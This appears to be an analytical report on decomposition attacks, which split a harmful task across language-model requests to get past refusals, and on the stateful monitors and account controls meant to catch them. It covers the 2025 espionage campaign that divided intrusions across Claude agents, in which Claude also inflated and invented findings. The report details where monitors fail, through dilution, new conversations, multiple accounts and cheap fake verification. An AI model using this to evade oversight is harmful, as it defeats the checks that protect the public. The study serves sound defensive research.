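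An attacker might also find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer despite its refusal training. Jones and colleagues tried only weak jailbreaks and suspect that stronger ones would work better than their combinations of models on some tasks. They argue that combinations will still be useful if jailbreaks become difficult or impossible, because attackers have limited skill. A model that refuses every harmful request would still write the harmless code that a weaker model needs. This is the most persuasive reason to test models against divided tasks even while easier attacks exist, though developers would still have to decide which weakness to fix first.

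A developer that wants to measure its own model's contribution could run four comparisons.

| Task given | Model | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, whole | The developer's model | Whether ordinary refusals work |
| Harmful, divided | The developer's model, with and without a weaker partner | How often division succeeds |
| Harmful, whole and divided | The best models the attacker could otherwise use | What the attacker could do anyway |
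| Harmless but equally difficult, whole and divided | The developer's model | How much division helps regardless of refusals |

The third comparison takes the most judgment, because a state agency and a lone amateur have different alternatives. The developer should name the attacker before it sees the results, since it could otherwise pick one whose alternatives make its model look unimportant.

### Do developers' capability tiers cover combinations?

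The largest AI developers publish frameworks with their own risk tiers, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that assigned these tiers by testing the model alone would miss what it can do with tools or with another company's model. The current frameworks deal with tools better than with other models.

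Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) applies its critical capability levels to "frontier AI models or systems". The company defines each level as the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm, so in practice it starts from a model. But its evaluations also include extra computation and scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools), because the company aims to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. The evaluations therefore cover an agent made of a Google model and a few ordinary tools, at least if the evaluators anticipate it.

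In its framework, Google DeepMind says it expects faster progress in AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gives this as a reason against the most expensive security for the model's weights, since a thief would not get the rest of the system. That reasoning is sound for theft, but when progress depends on the whole system, it is harder to assign a tier by looking at one model.

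Most of the thresholds set by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refer to "AI systems". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, defines one threshold by whether such systems can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy also states that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", but that passage is about whether one company's precautions do any good when its competitors take none, and it doesn't create a tier for Claude used together with a competitor's model.

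The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to rating a system as a whole. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company can meet the second test even if no single model is responsible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it did so in November. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first classifies the company's progress and the second classifies a single model.

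Anthropic (2026) also says its regular Risk Reports cover risk "across all our deployed models". Such a report could consider how an attacker might divide work among several Claude models. It would have more difficulty covering another company's model used alongside them, because Anthropic can't observe that use.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and remains the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026). Its wording focuses on the model. The self-improvement threshold, as quoted in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, begins with "the model's impact" on OpenAI's own researchers. Decisions also concern single models. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not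 rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evaluations covered Astra's work as a coding agent, so OpenAI must have given it at least some tools.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models in the systemic-risk tier, which the Act assigns to one model at a time. The Code also bases its own risk tiers on model capabilities, although it calls for providers to take account of the software and tools people will use with a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the company's practices under the Code and California's law, likewise applies to "models" covered by the Act.

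Anthropic and Google DeepMind define no thresholds for a model combined with another company's model. Google DeepMind does consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk of releasing its own model probably low.

Lowering the risk estimate because another model has weak safeguards is right when that model is a substitute, meaning that the attacker could use it for the whole task. It can be wrong when the other model is a complement, which does only what the developer's model refuses to do. Mixtral was close to a substitute for Claude 3 Opus for writing flawed code, because it gained little from Opus. Llama 2 70B was a complement, because it was nearly useless alone but its availability made Opus more dangerous. An assessor who only checks whether other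 models have weak safeguards can't tell these cases apart, and may lower the risk estimate when it should rise.

Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version of a model if that version is materially more capable. But a competitor's release can create a dangerous combination of models without any change to Google's, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing for as long as a model is available. Testing every pair of models would be impractical, but a developer could rerun a fixed set of divided tasks whenever a clearly stronger model with public weights appears. Google DeepMind's framework already allows the company to revise a risk assessment after release, so Google could add this trigger without redefining its tiers.

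## Monitor requests together instead of one at a time

Tests with divided tasks measure how often a developer's model would help an attacker. To catch that attacker, the developer has to look at several requests together, because one part of an attack may be identical to a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same capability. A stateless safeguard, which scores each request on its own, gives both the same score, so it blocks both or neither. For requests like these, it always stops equal shares of attackers and innocent users, however good it is.

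In practice, the wording of harmful and harmless requests often differs a little, so a filter can sometimes tell them apart. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well filters do this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They used AUC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. After training on a fifth of the test's own prompts, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Even with this unrealistic advantage, it ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly when the questions were divided.

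Checking messages one at a time works better when the parts aren't really harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), a monitor that saw only an agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90 on divided tasks, probably because the agent often took an openly harmful step well before the end. Better single-message checks are therefore worth having, but they mostly catch attackers who divide their tasks badly.

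### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues built a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure both how much division helps an attacker and how well a monitor with memory can notice it. Existing questions were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so an attacker had no refusals to avoid. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then kept a question only if it passed three filters:

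- GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused to answer.
- Two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, usually got it wrong.

About 1% of the candidate questions were kept, 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. No expert confirmed the answers, so the answer key contains any mistake the three strong models shared.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B split each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, with up to 12 calls to the stronger model per question.

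| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Division had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly. But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the attacker's gain. Qwen got roughly 30% right when it answered the parts itself, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. The gain can disappear if the attacker has a better model. Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, answered 73% of the questions with or without GPT-5's help, although it gained 12 points from Gemini 2.5.

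Splitting questions into parts lowered accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer directly. The benefit here therefore came from avoiding refusals, not from making the questions easier, whereas the agents in DecompBench probably also benefited from receiving a ready-made plan.

### What to remember

A monitor that checks all the requests in a conversation together is the easiest to build, because the service already has the text. But a user can start a new conversation for each part, and then the monitor has no more information than a filter that checks each request separately. Checking all of an account's conversations together covers this case. Checking across accounts could catch a group that shares the work, but only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

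An account may have thousands of past requests, too many for a model to reread with every new one, so the provider has to decide what to keep. The simplest choice is to keep a rolling window of the most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when a large share of the requests are harmful, but fails when many unrelated requests push the harmful ones out of the window.

Averaging suspicion scores over the whole history has a similar weakness. If nine requests score 1 out of 10 and one scores 9, the average is only 1.8. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) avoids averages by blocking a request if any one of several checks flags it as dangerous, though each extra check adds false alarms.

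Brown and colleagues instead scored every request separately and saved each account's 30 most suspicious. A second model then judged the user by reading those 30 together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the saved requests helped much more when the judge could reason about what they had in common.

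The memory also remained effective when attackers sent mostly harmless requests. The table shows the share of flags that were correct when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Single requests | Account memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Even with memory, more than four in five flags were wrong. (The paper's false-positive rates equal one minus the share of correct flags in every row, so they can't be the share of harmless users flagged.) A provider could use such a flag to choose accounts for closer review, but banning people automatically on this evidence would be reckless.

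### Reading the whole conversation

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that rereads the user's requests as each new one arrives and estimates the probability that the series is malicious. The paper's dataset, DecomposedHarm, includes 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of agent tasks. Each harmful series has 3 to 13 parts, with a median of 7. The paper reports that cheap models work well as monitors, and that mixing in unrelated requests makes a harmful purpose harder to recognize.

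Pramod and colleagues turned these series into full records of an agent at work, using the model Gemma 4 to write the agent's messages and tool results. They added records of prompt injection attacks, bringing the total to about 6,200 records. They then tested 17 monitor configurations, including prompts from Chen and colleagues.

They measured both whether and when a monitor caught an attack. A flag counts as timely if it falls between the agent's first harmful step and the step that achieves the attacker's goal. The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless records.

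| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Divided tasks caught | Caught in time | AUC on injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation | The tasks' combined intent | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotes chosen by another model | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |
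| Requests and tool results (a prompt from Chen and colleagues) | The chance of a malicious goal | 94% | 14% | 0.51 |

The simple prompt from Chen and colleagues caught almost as many divided tasks as the best monitor. Some of their other prompts, with worked examples, gave the top suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of harmless records, so they had no usable threshold. Monitors that rated the text instead of the agent's actions performed close to chance on injections. Every injection record, including the harmless ones, contained an outsider's instruction, and only the agent's response showed whether the agent had obeyed it.

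In this test, inserting an unrelated request into about half the gaps between harmful requests lowered Gemma's catch rate by only one to five percentage points. Brown and colleagues studied far heavier dilution, with so many unrelated requests that the harmful ones no longer fit in the monitor's input.

Most of the badly timed flags were too early. An early flag still stops the attack, but the monitor would also flag innocent users whose conversations begin the same way. The timing score is also somewhat harsh, because it counts a flag as early if it falls on the user's request just before the agent's first harmful step. If only flags on the agent's messages count, the timely share for the monitor in the table's second row rises from 17% to 41%.

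A 10% false-alarm limit is also generous, since a busy service could have thousands of flags to review every day. At a 2% limit, the three main monitors had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type.

### When to intervene

A provider can check a request before the model answers it, check the answer before the user sees it, or investigate later. Checking before the model answers suits agents because, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out, a single response can start irreversible actions. But the monitor then can't use evidence that only the response would reveal. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that judges each reply after sending it and uses the result at the next turn, because one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. That reasoning doesn't cover the last reply, because the attacker may not return for another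 turn.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, chose to check each reply before delivery. Their monitor, TurnGate, tries to block the conversation at the turn that would give the user enough information to cause harm. If $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $q_t$ the new question, $r_t$ the model's draft reply and $g$ the harmful goal, that turn is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, r_t, g) = 1\},$$

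where Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve $g$. Blocking before $t^*$ withholds answers that were still safe to give, and blocking after it is too late. The same questions can have a different $t^*$, or none, if the model's answers stay general.

To train and test TurnGate, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. A simulated attacker chose each question based on the earlier answers. The harmless conversations used similar technical terms, so a monitor could not rely on vocabulary alone to tell the two kinds apart.

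| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, run on GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the replies as well | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

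TurnGate clearly had the best balance, although it runs on a model with only 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning reduced TurnGate's missed attacks by about 20 percentage points, but about 13 of those points were attacks that TurnGate now blocked too early. It also blocked one in six harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic use on a public service.

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the draft reply. The argument is sound in principle, but their table doesn't show that seeing the replies is why TurnGate did well. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it could read the replies than when it used the request-only method, though it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. Training on labeled turns seems to have contributed more to TurnGate's results than access to the replies.

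That training transferred only partly to new subjects. TurnGate missed 21% of cybersecurity attacks after training on cybersecurity, but 50% after training on chemistry. It also did worse against attackers who could adapt and try again. Their success rate was 26% after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds, though competing defenses did worse. TurnGate's memory covers only one conversation, so a provider could probably stop more of these repeated attacks by counting blocked conversations on each account.

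*TRACE* (2026) uses a scale that distinguishes a conversation heading in a harmful direction from one in which a helpful answer would itself be harmful. Instead of blocking the first kind of conversation, a provider could answer the safe questions in it and watch the account more closely.

These monitors can't be ranked against each other because they were tested under different conditions, so TurnGate's 82% doesn't show that it is worse than a monitor that scored 94%. A prompt from Chen and colleagues caught 94% of the divided tasks in Pramod and colleagues' test while flagging at most 10% of harmless records. In Shen and colleagues' test, the same method caught 59% of attacks and blocked 35% of harmless conversations. The two tests used different models. Pramod and colleagues' agent tasks also often included an openly harmful step, while Shen and colleagues' chemistry and cybersecurity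 attacks consisted of questions that resembled the harmless ones.

### Cost and delay

A stateless monitor reads each message once, but one that rereads the conversation at every message reads the early messages many times. For 40 messages of 250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the first monitor reads 10,000 tokens and the second reads

$$250 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 205{,}000.$$

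If every second message is the agent's, checking only at those messages would cut this to 105,000. A fixed-size memory takes less compute for long histories. The account memory that Brown and colleagues built never holds more than 30 requests, so the compute needed for each check stops growing once the memory is full.

Pramod and colleagues add that asking a monitor to reason step by step can make its output 10 to 100 times longer. Small models make this affordable for some purposes. On divided tasks, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model, which supports what Chen and colleagues reported about cheap models. On injections, the best AUC among these monitors fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest.

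Delay depends on where the check happens. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate adds negligible time to each turn. But a service that normally shows its answer word by word would have to withhold it until the model had finished, and users would notice the wait. Reviewing accounts in the background causes no delay, but by the time a review happens, the user may already have what they wanted.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

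In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its coding agent, in what is now the best-documented real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them.

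The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software, not Claude, tracked the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

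According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying affected organizations. They estimated the AI's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. At the peak of the attack, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the error a day later.

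The case supports monitoring whole accounts, because the relevant pattern extended over many sessions. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group used, how investigators linked them or which signal alerted them. If it was mainly the speed of the requests, a slower group might have escaped notice. The report also contains no server addresses or samples of malicious code that other security teams could use to check its claims, so most of the details are supported only by the company's word.

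In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and compared this espionage group with other attackers. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to a standard catalog of attack techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out for how it connected the techniques and let an agent carry them out. A monitor that only counts suspicious techniques could therefore rank the most dangerous user among the ordinary ones.

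The share of these actors that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how many attackers the company missed or how many innocent users it investigated.

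### Later cases

Other attackers have since adopted the campaign's method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now uses the method, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can download software that does much of what the spies' own tools did. The report covers the most notable cases the company found, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

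In one of these cases, criminals stole an API key, the credential that connects a company's software to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Monitoring by account would mix the attacker's requests with the real owner's, and banning the account would also cut off the owner. Comparing recent activity with the account's past, or keeping a separate history for each key, would help.

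### How errors show

When a monitor misses a slow attack, its records usually show nothing unusual. In the payroll example, an analyst could ask for the total pay of ten people in March and of nine people in April, with hundreds of other questions in between. A rolling window would have dropped the March query by the time the April query arrived. The memory of the 30 most suspicious requests might not contain either query, because neither looks suspicious. Such a memory depends on harmful parts being at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests, which is least true of the best-divided tasks.

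A monitor could instead record what the user has learned. For payroll, it would store which groups the analyst had asked about and compare each new group with them. This is practical when the provider knows which secret it is protecting, but a monitor for a general chatbot would need a list of dangerous goals and a way to judge progress toward each.

Providers also can't rely on victims to report every attack the monitor misses. They could insert test tasks, each divided into requests spread over days or months, into realistic account histories and measure how many the monitor catches. The test tasks would have to meet the conditions for a real decomposition attack.

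False alarms are easier to find because some of the people affected will complain. False alarms are most likely among users whose normal work resembles part of an attack, such as security testers and chemists. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used the company's models at each step of fraudulent job applications, from cover letters to interview answers. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so a monitor that flagged everyone who asked for all of it would mostly flag honest applicants. It would need another clue, such as one account applying under several names.

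Monitors can also flag refusals. Pramod and colleagues created records in which the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step. Most monitor models still flagged 28% to 48% of them, even when told to rate the agent's actions. For a system that blocks replies, these are false alarms, since the agent had already prevented the harm. A team investigating accounts might want these flags, because a person refused by one agent may try again elsewhere.

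### Privacy and retention

A stateful monitor creates a privacy risk because it has to keep information about past requests, while a stateless filter can delete each request as soon as it has checked it. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The more effective designs increase this risk because they follow people across conversations and for longer. A memory of the 30 most suspicious requests may be small, but it could include a patient's questions about an overdose or a journalist's about a weapon, and it would be an attractive target for thieves.

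Linking accounts could also make honest users give up some anonymity, including those with good reasons to want it, such as dissidents. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers might require stronger proof of identity or payment so that attackers can't easily open new accounts, and honest users would have to meet the same requirements.

One way to reduce these costs is to keep summaries instead of full conversations. Anthropic's Clio system groups millions of conversation snippets to reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues note that it has no published detection rates. Other evidence is mixed. In Pramod and colleagues' test, the monitor given only selected quotes and the user's first message did about as well as those given everything. Shen and colleagues had a small model summarize each conversation and passed the summary to a safety filter. The two filters they tried still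 missed 82% and 99% of attacks, about as many as with the full text.

Summaries also protect users less than they seem to, because a model must read the full text to write them. They do limit what employees, thieves and courts can find later. But a summary may omit a harmless-looking detail needed to recognize the pattern, and nobody can recover that detail once the original is deleted.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep short summaries and scores for most accounts and store full text only after a flag. The full text would be kept for a fixed period, and few people would be allowed to read it. The period limits what the monitor can catch, since an attack spread over three months won't be visible in records kept for 30 days. A provider should test the monitor on exactly the records it plans to keep, because results from full conversations may not hold for summaries.

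## Weigh blocked misuse against blocked ordinary users

A monitor that reads requests in groups must first decide how to group them. If it groups them by account, it misses people who share answers across accounts. If it treats all customers as one group, it will find unrelated customers who have, between them, asked for every part of something dangerous, and it will block some of them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best compromise available to a provider that can't tell which accounts share answers.

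### Why matched benign requests are the hard case

Two payroll analysts who each ask for one of the totals may be writing separate reports or planning to compare results. The database receives the same two queries either way, so an honest analyst's query differs from an attacker's only in how the result is later used.

Sun and colleagues prove the general version. If two situations have identical requests, accounts and timing, any monitor makes the same decisions in both, even if the users pool their answers in one and keep them separate in the other. A stronger language model would not help distinguish them, and neither would reading the draft answers, since the service produces those from the same requests.

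Unrelated requests are much easier to handle because a monitor can learn to ignore them, but counting them in the block rate can hide the harm to honest users. In one of the study's traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of benign traffic. A monitor that blocked a quarter of them would block only about 0.016% of benign traffic, but most of the people affected might be security engineers doing their jobs.

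### The best possible result with one attempt

Suppose an attacker needs every part of a task. Let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched benign requests for part $i$ of task $h$. The defender can stop the task by blocking all requests for any one part, so the minimum number of benign requests blocked is $d_h = \min_i c_{hi}$. The total for protecting every task is $D = \sum_h d_h$.

If the defender blocks $B$ matched benign requests on average, the lowest achievable worst-task success rate, meaning the attacker's success rate on the least protected task, is

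$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

For example, suppose honest users make 10 requests for one part of a task and 40 for the other, and make 20 and 25 requests for the two parts of a second task. Then $D = 10 + 20 = 30$. A defender willing to block 15 honest requests on average can reduce the success rate to 50%, but no further.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker fixes a plan in advance and gets one attempt at each part.
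- Nobody can complete a task without all its listed parts.
- Each matched benign request counts toward only one part of one task.
- Given everything the defender can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that part. This is called exchangeability.
- The defender knows which part of each task is cheapest to block, and can make one random choice that covers the whole attack.

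The proof starts from exchangeability. If the defender blocks the attacker's request for a part with probability $P$, it must also block an average of $c_{hi}P$ honest requests for that part, since it can't tell them apart. To hold the success rate on every task to at most $q$, it has to block some part of each task with probability at least $1 - q$, which costs at least $d_h(1-q)$ honest requests per task. No request counts twice, so the costs add up:

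$$B \ge \sum_h d_h(1-q) = D(1-q), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad q \ge 1 - \frac{B}{D}.$$

A crude policy achieves this limit. With probability $B/D$, the defender blocks every request for the part of each task that can be blocked with the least harm to ordinary users, and otherwise it blocks nothing. No provider would run a service this way, but the policy proves that the limit is exact.

### What a 1% limit buys

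The study's main dataset has 11,393 matched benign requests and $D = 1{,}998$. Full protection therefore blocks 1,998 of them, or 17.5%. A provider that blocks at most 1% can afford about 114, which leaves a worst-task success rate of

$$1 - \frac{114}{1998} \approx 94\%.$$

Halving the success rate would cost 8.8%.

The researchers chose the 1% limit, and it isn't a measurement of what users will tolerate. A provider also doesn't have to protect all tasks equally. Fully protecting one of the dataset's 91 tasks means blocking about 22 honest requests on average, so the 114 blocks allowed under the limit could fully protect about five tasks. Sun and colleagues calculate that a defender who picks the tasks requiring the fewest blocks can stop a quarter of them by blocking 2.2% of matched requests. Lowering the success rate on every task by a quarter requires blocking about 4.4%.

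It would make more sense to block harmless parts only for the most dangerous tasks. Preventing an attack on a hospital justifies inconveniencing a few dozen programmers, but preventing a defaced website probably doesn't. Blocking a part also inconveniences more people on a popular service, because more honest users ask for it.

### Ten policies tested on 91 tasks

To compare actual monitors, the researchers built synthetic programming tasks with unauthorized goals and ran them only in a sandbox. They kept a task if two commercial models refused the full task, a weaker model couldn't do it alone, the protected service answered each part, and the assembled program passed its tests. These conditions closely match those for a genuine decomposition attack. Of 491 candidates, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had at least ten matched benign requests for every part. Language models wrote the benign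 requests by moving each part into an ordinary setting, and a request counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's.

Of the ten policies, one had no defense, eight were filters or monitors, and one was a privileged monitor that had exact information about which part each request supplied. The researchers set thresholds on separate tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They used 21 of the 91 tasks for the main evaluation and added 23 tasks from families that were new to the monitors. Every policy stayed within the limit for unrelated requests.

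| Policy | Attack success, main tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern filter | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (a guard model) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Monitor with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
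| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Three other monitors | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both limits reduced attack success below 97.6% on the main tasks or 99% on the new families. The running-summary monitor stopped almost every attack on the new families, but only by blocking nearly two thirds of the honest requests.

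In the last row, a monitor with perfect recognition stopped every attack when it treated all accounts as one user, but it also blocked more than a fifth of matched requests. When the same monitor kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests and every attack succeeded. Better understanding of the requests can't fix this. Five of the ordinary monitors already distinguished relevant requests from unrelated ones with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher, but on the main tasks, the running-summary monitor blocked 0.65% of attack requests and 0.64% of matched ones.

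The results for the individual monitors deserve less weight. Four of them used a language model with only 2 billion parameters and read just the first 400 characters of each request. Background text filled that space in 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests, so these monitors never reached the question. When Sun and colleagues removed the background text, the scores still couldn't reliably separate attack requests from matched ones, which supports their explanation. But the table is a poor guide to how well a strong monitor that reads the whole request would perform.

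### When ordinary users form recognizable groups

The 17.5% figure applies when honest requests come from accounts as unfamiliar as the attacker's. Many honest users are more familiar to the provider. A company's security team may ask for the same kind of help from the same account for months, and a provider that recognizes the team can allow its request while blocking an identical one from a stranger. The provider blocks roughly one of the team's requests at the start, before confirming who they are, but this matters less as the team makes more requests.

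In the study's most favorable arrangement, honest requests for each part came from one stable group, and full protection blocked 0.80% of them, within the 1% limit. In 800 arrangements between the two extremes, a simple rule that treats unfamiliar groups with suspicion left a median success rate of 80% at the 1% limit, with most results between 36% and 91%. A provider would have to measure how regularly its users return before it could expect the better figure. Repeated attempts greatly weaken even this defense, so familiarity can't be the only safeguard.

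The rule also shifts the burden onto newcomers, because a student who opens an account to learn about network security looks as unfamiliar as an attacker.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem is sound, but the experiment can't show that the theorem's central assumption holds in practice. The researchers kept everything the monitors could see fixed and rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so the attacker was indistinguishable by design. They did this to stop a monitor from succeeding by spotting some quirk of the dataset. They also say that public data don't show how often people pool answers or which accounts belong together.

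The 17.5% also depends on how the dataset was built. With four parts per task and equal demand for each, full protection would block 25% of ordinary users' requests. Uneven demand lowers that share, because the defender can block the part that the fewest honest people want. If no honest person wants a part, blocking it affects no ordinary users. The main dataset contains no such tasks, since every part had to have at least ten matched requests, but real harmful projects may well include an unusual step. A provider should look for one before concluding that guarding against a task would block too many ordinary users. The share also falls when tasks have parts in common, and it was 13.4% when 80% of parts were shared.

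All the tasks involved programming, and the protected service was a DeepSeek model as it behaved on 30 July 2026. Honest users who ask chemistry questions or request personal data might be quite different from those who ask for help with programming.

Real attackers also leave evidence that the model excludes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' private reasoning, which a rival can use to help train its own models. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in July, and it announced the disruption on 30 September. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, so the accounts could evidently be linked. But a campaign that large gives investigators far more to compare than someone who needs only four answers does.

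A provider that wants a better trade-off therefore needs evidence from outside the requests, or some control over what people can do with the answers.

### Verified identity

A provider that knows several accounts belong to one person can monitor them together. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for a few uses, including access to certain capabilities. Users must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Businesses also supply a registration number.

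These checks exclude people without a suitable document, and a valid digital driver's license doesn't count. They also reduce privacy. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. Either company may have to disclose data in response to a legal order. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worry about how the companies will store and use it.

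Identity checks don't reveal who cooperates with whom. Both payroll analysts are verified employees, but the firm still can't tell whether they will compare their totals.

### Costs for new accounts

A provider can instead make each new identity expensive. Many websites ask for a code sent to a phone number, but an attacker can fake this verification for very little money. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a fake phone verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025. It cost $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

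These averages come from over 500 websites, not AI services in particular, but they give a sense of scale. 15,000 accounts would cost about $3,900 at the American price and $74,000 at the Japanese price. The higher price might discourage a bulk operation, but neither would stop a criminal who needs only a few accounts.

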